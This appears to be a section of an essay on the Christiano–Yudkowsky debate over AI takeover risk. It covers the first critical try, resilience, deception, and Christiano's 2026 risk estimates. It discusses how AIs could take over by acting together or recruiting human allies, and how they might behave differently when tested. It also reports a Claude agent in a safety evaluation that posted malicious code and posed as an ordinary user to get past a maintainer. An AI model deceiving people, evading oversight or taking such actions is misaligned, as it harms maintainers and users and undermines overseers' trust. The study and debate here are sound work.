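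Spreading power among AIs may change the critical try without removing it. Christiano's 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a future in which AI systems do most of the monitoring, policing and fighting. Even in his optimistic scenarios, those systems could take over if they acted together. The difference is that people do not let AI systems reach this position until they are confident the systems would not try to take over.

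Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on society's ability to withstand failures. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defence besides alignment, and argue that resilience, the most neglected kind, must become central. They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society.

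If resilience made most failures recoverable, people could learn by trial and error. For example, if society could recover from 99 in every 100 serious AI failures, it would have a 90 per cent chance of recovering from all of the first ten, and could learn from each. The low-stakes argument for retraining relies on a similar condition, that no single decision matters too much.

It is less clear whether resilience could contain a system that actively resists control. Kapoor and colleagues set out a research programme but do not estimate how often such defences would hold. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, which is evidence about the pace of progress rather than about containment. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano argued that an AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. *Expert warns AI could create confusion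 to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that the public might not know whether the problem came from the AI, the government or the technology companies. Institutions that can absorb an accident might be much less effective against such an opponent.

### Does evidence from weaker systems carry over?

Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments. He says Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Researchers can build small models of the expected failures, study how AI systems work internally, and study deception before AIs are good at it. Christiano thinks the larger difficulty is institutional, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

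*AGI Ruin* accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so the dispute is over whether they can gather enough. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, one participant says that the disagreement must be about how much evidence carries over, and that the post's arguments can't settle the amount. A defender of Yudkowsky replies that Yudkowsky has always been asking whether people can learn enough. The defender compares this to asking whether a painter can pay the rent, since the fact that paintings earn money doesn't show that this month's sales will cover it.

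Engineering offers precedents for both sides. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing, which succeeded on the first attempt because engineers had learned enough in similar but less dangerous conditions. One participant in the 2026 discussion describes the loss of the Mars Observer, in which vapour built up over 11 months and no sensor revealed the problem. Neither case settles the matter for AI. Unlike a spacecraft, an AI system may behave differently because it is being tested, a possibility Carlsmith considers particularly important.

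Deception is the hardest case for learning in advance. Yudkowsky guesses that about half the alignment problems of a superintelligent system will first appear after it becomes able to deceive its developers. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception first and, once they have solved it, study the remaining problems. This works only if they can tell they have solved it. In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that punishing small failures could teach an AI either to behave well or to make sure nobody notices, and that it was very unclear which would result. The two outcomes would look the same in a test that detects only visible misbehaviour.

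Weaker systems now show related failures. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports Christiano's account of a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent posed as an ordinary user to make the request look reasonable. This supports Christiano's prediction that researchers would get early evidence, but it doesn't show that a method that prevents such behaviour in today's systems would work on a system that could take over.

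### Christiano's estimate in 2026

Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky raises objections, but it begins by agreeing that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity. His recent estimates are more urgent. He opened his Hinton Lectures in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control and people cannot stop them. He puts the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

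A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he changed his view partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

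These figures are one expert's judgement and don't follow from any of the theorems about proxies or learning. They are compatible with his 2022 view that experiments on weaker systems are informative, because developers need time to learn from experiments. If finding, studying and fixing a failure takes six months, developers can do it six times in three years but only twice in one year.

According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves as progress accelerates. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check such work. Christiano argued in 2022 that checking research is usually much easier than producing it. When it isn't, people may approve reports that are confident but wrong, as the raters did.

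Christiano now wants developers to pause training larger and more capable models. According to Gibbs, he said in the lectures that an immediate slowdown was probably right, and that it should last until there is a way to slow AI development again when necessary.
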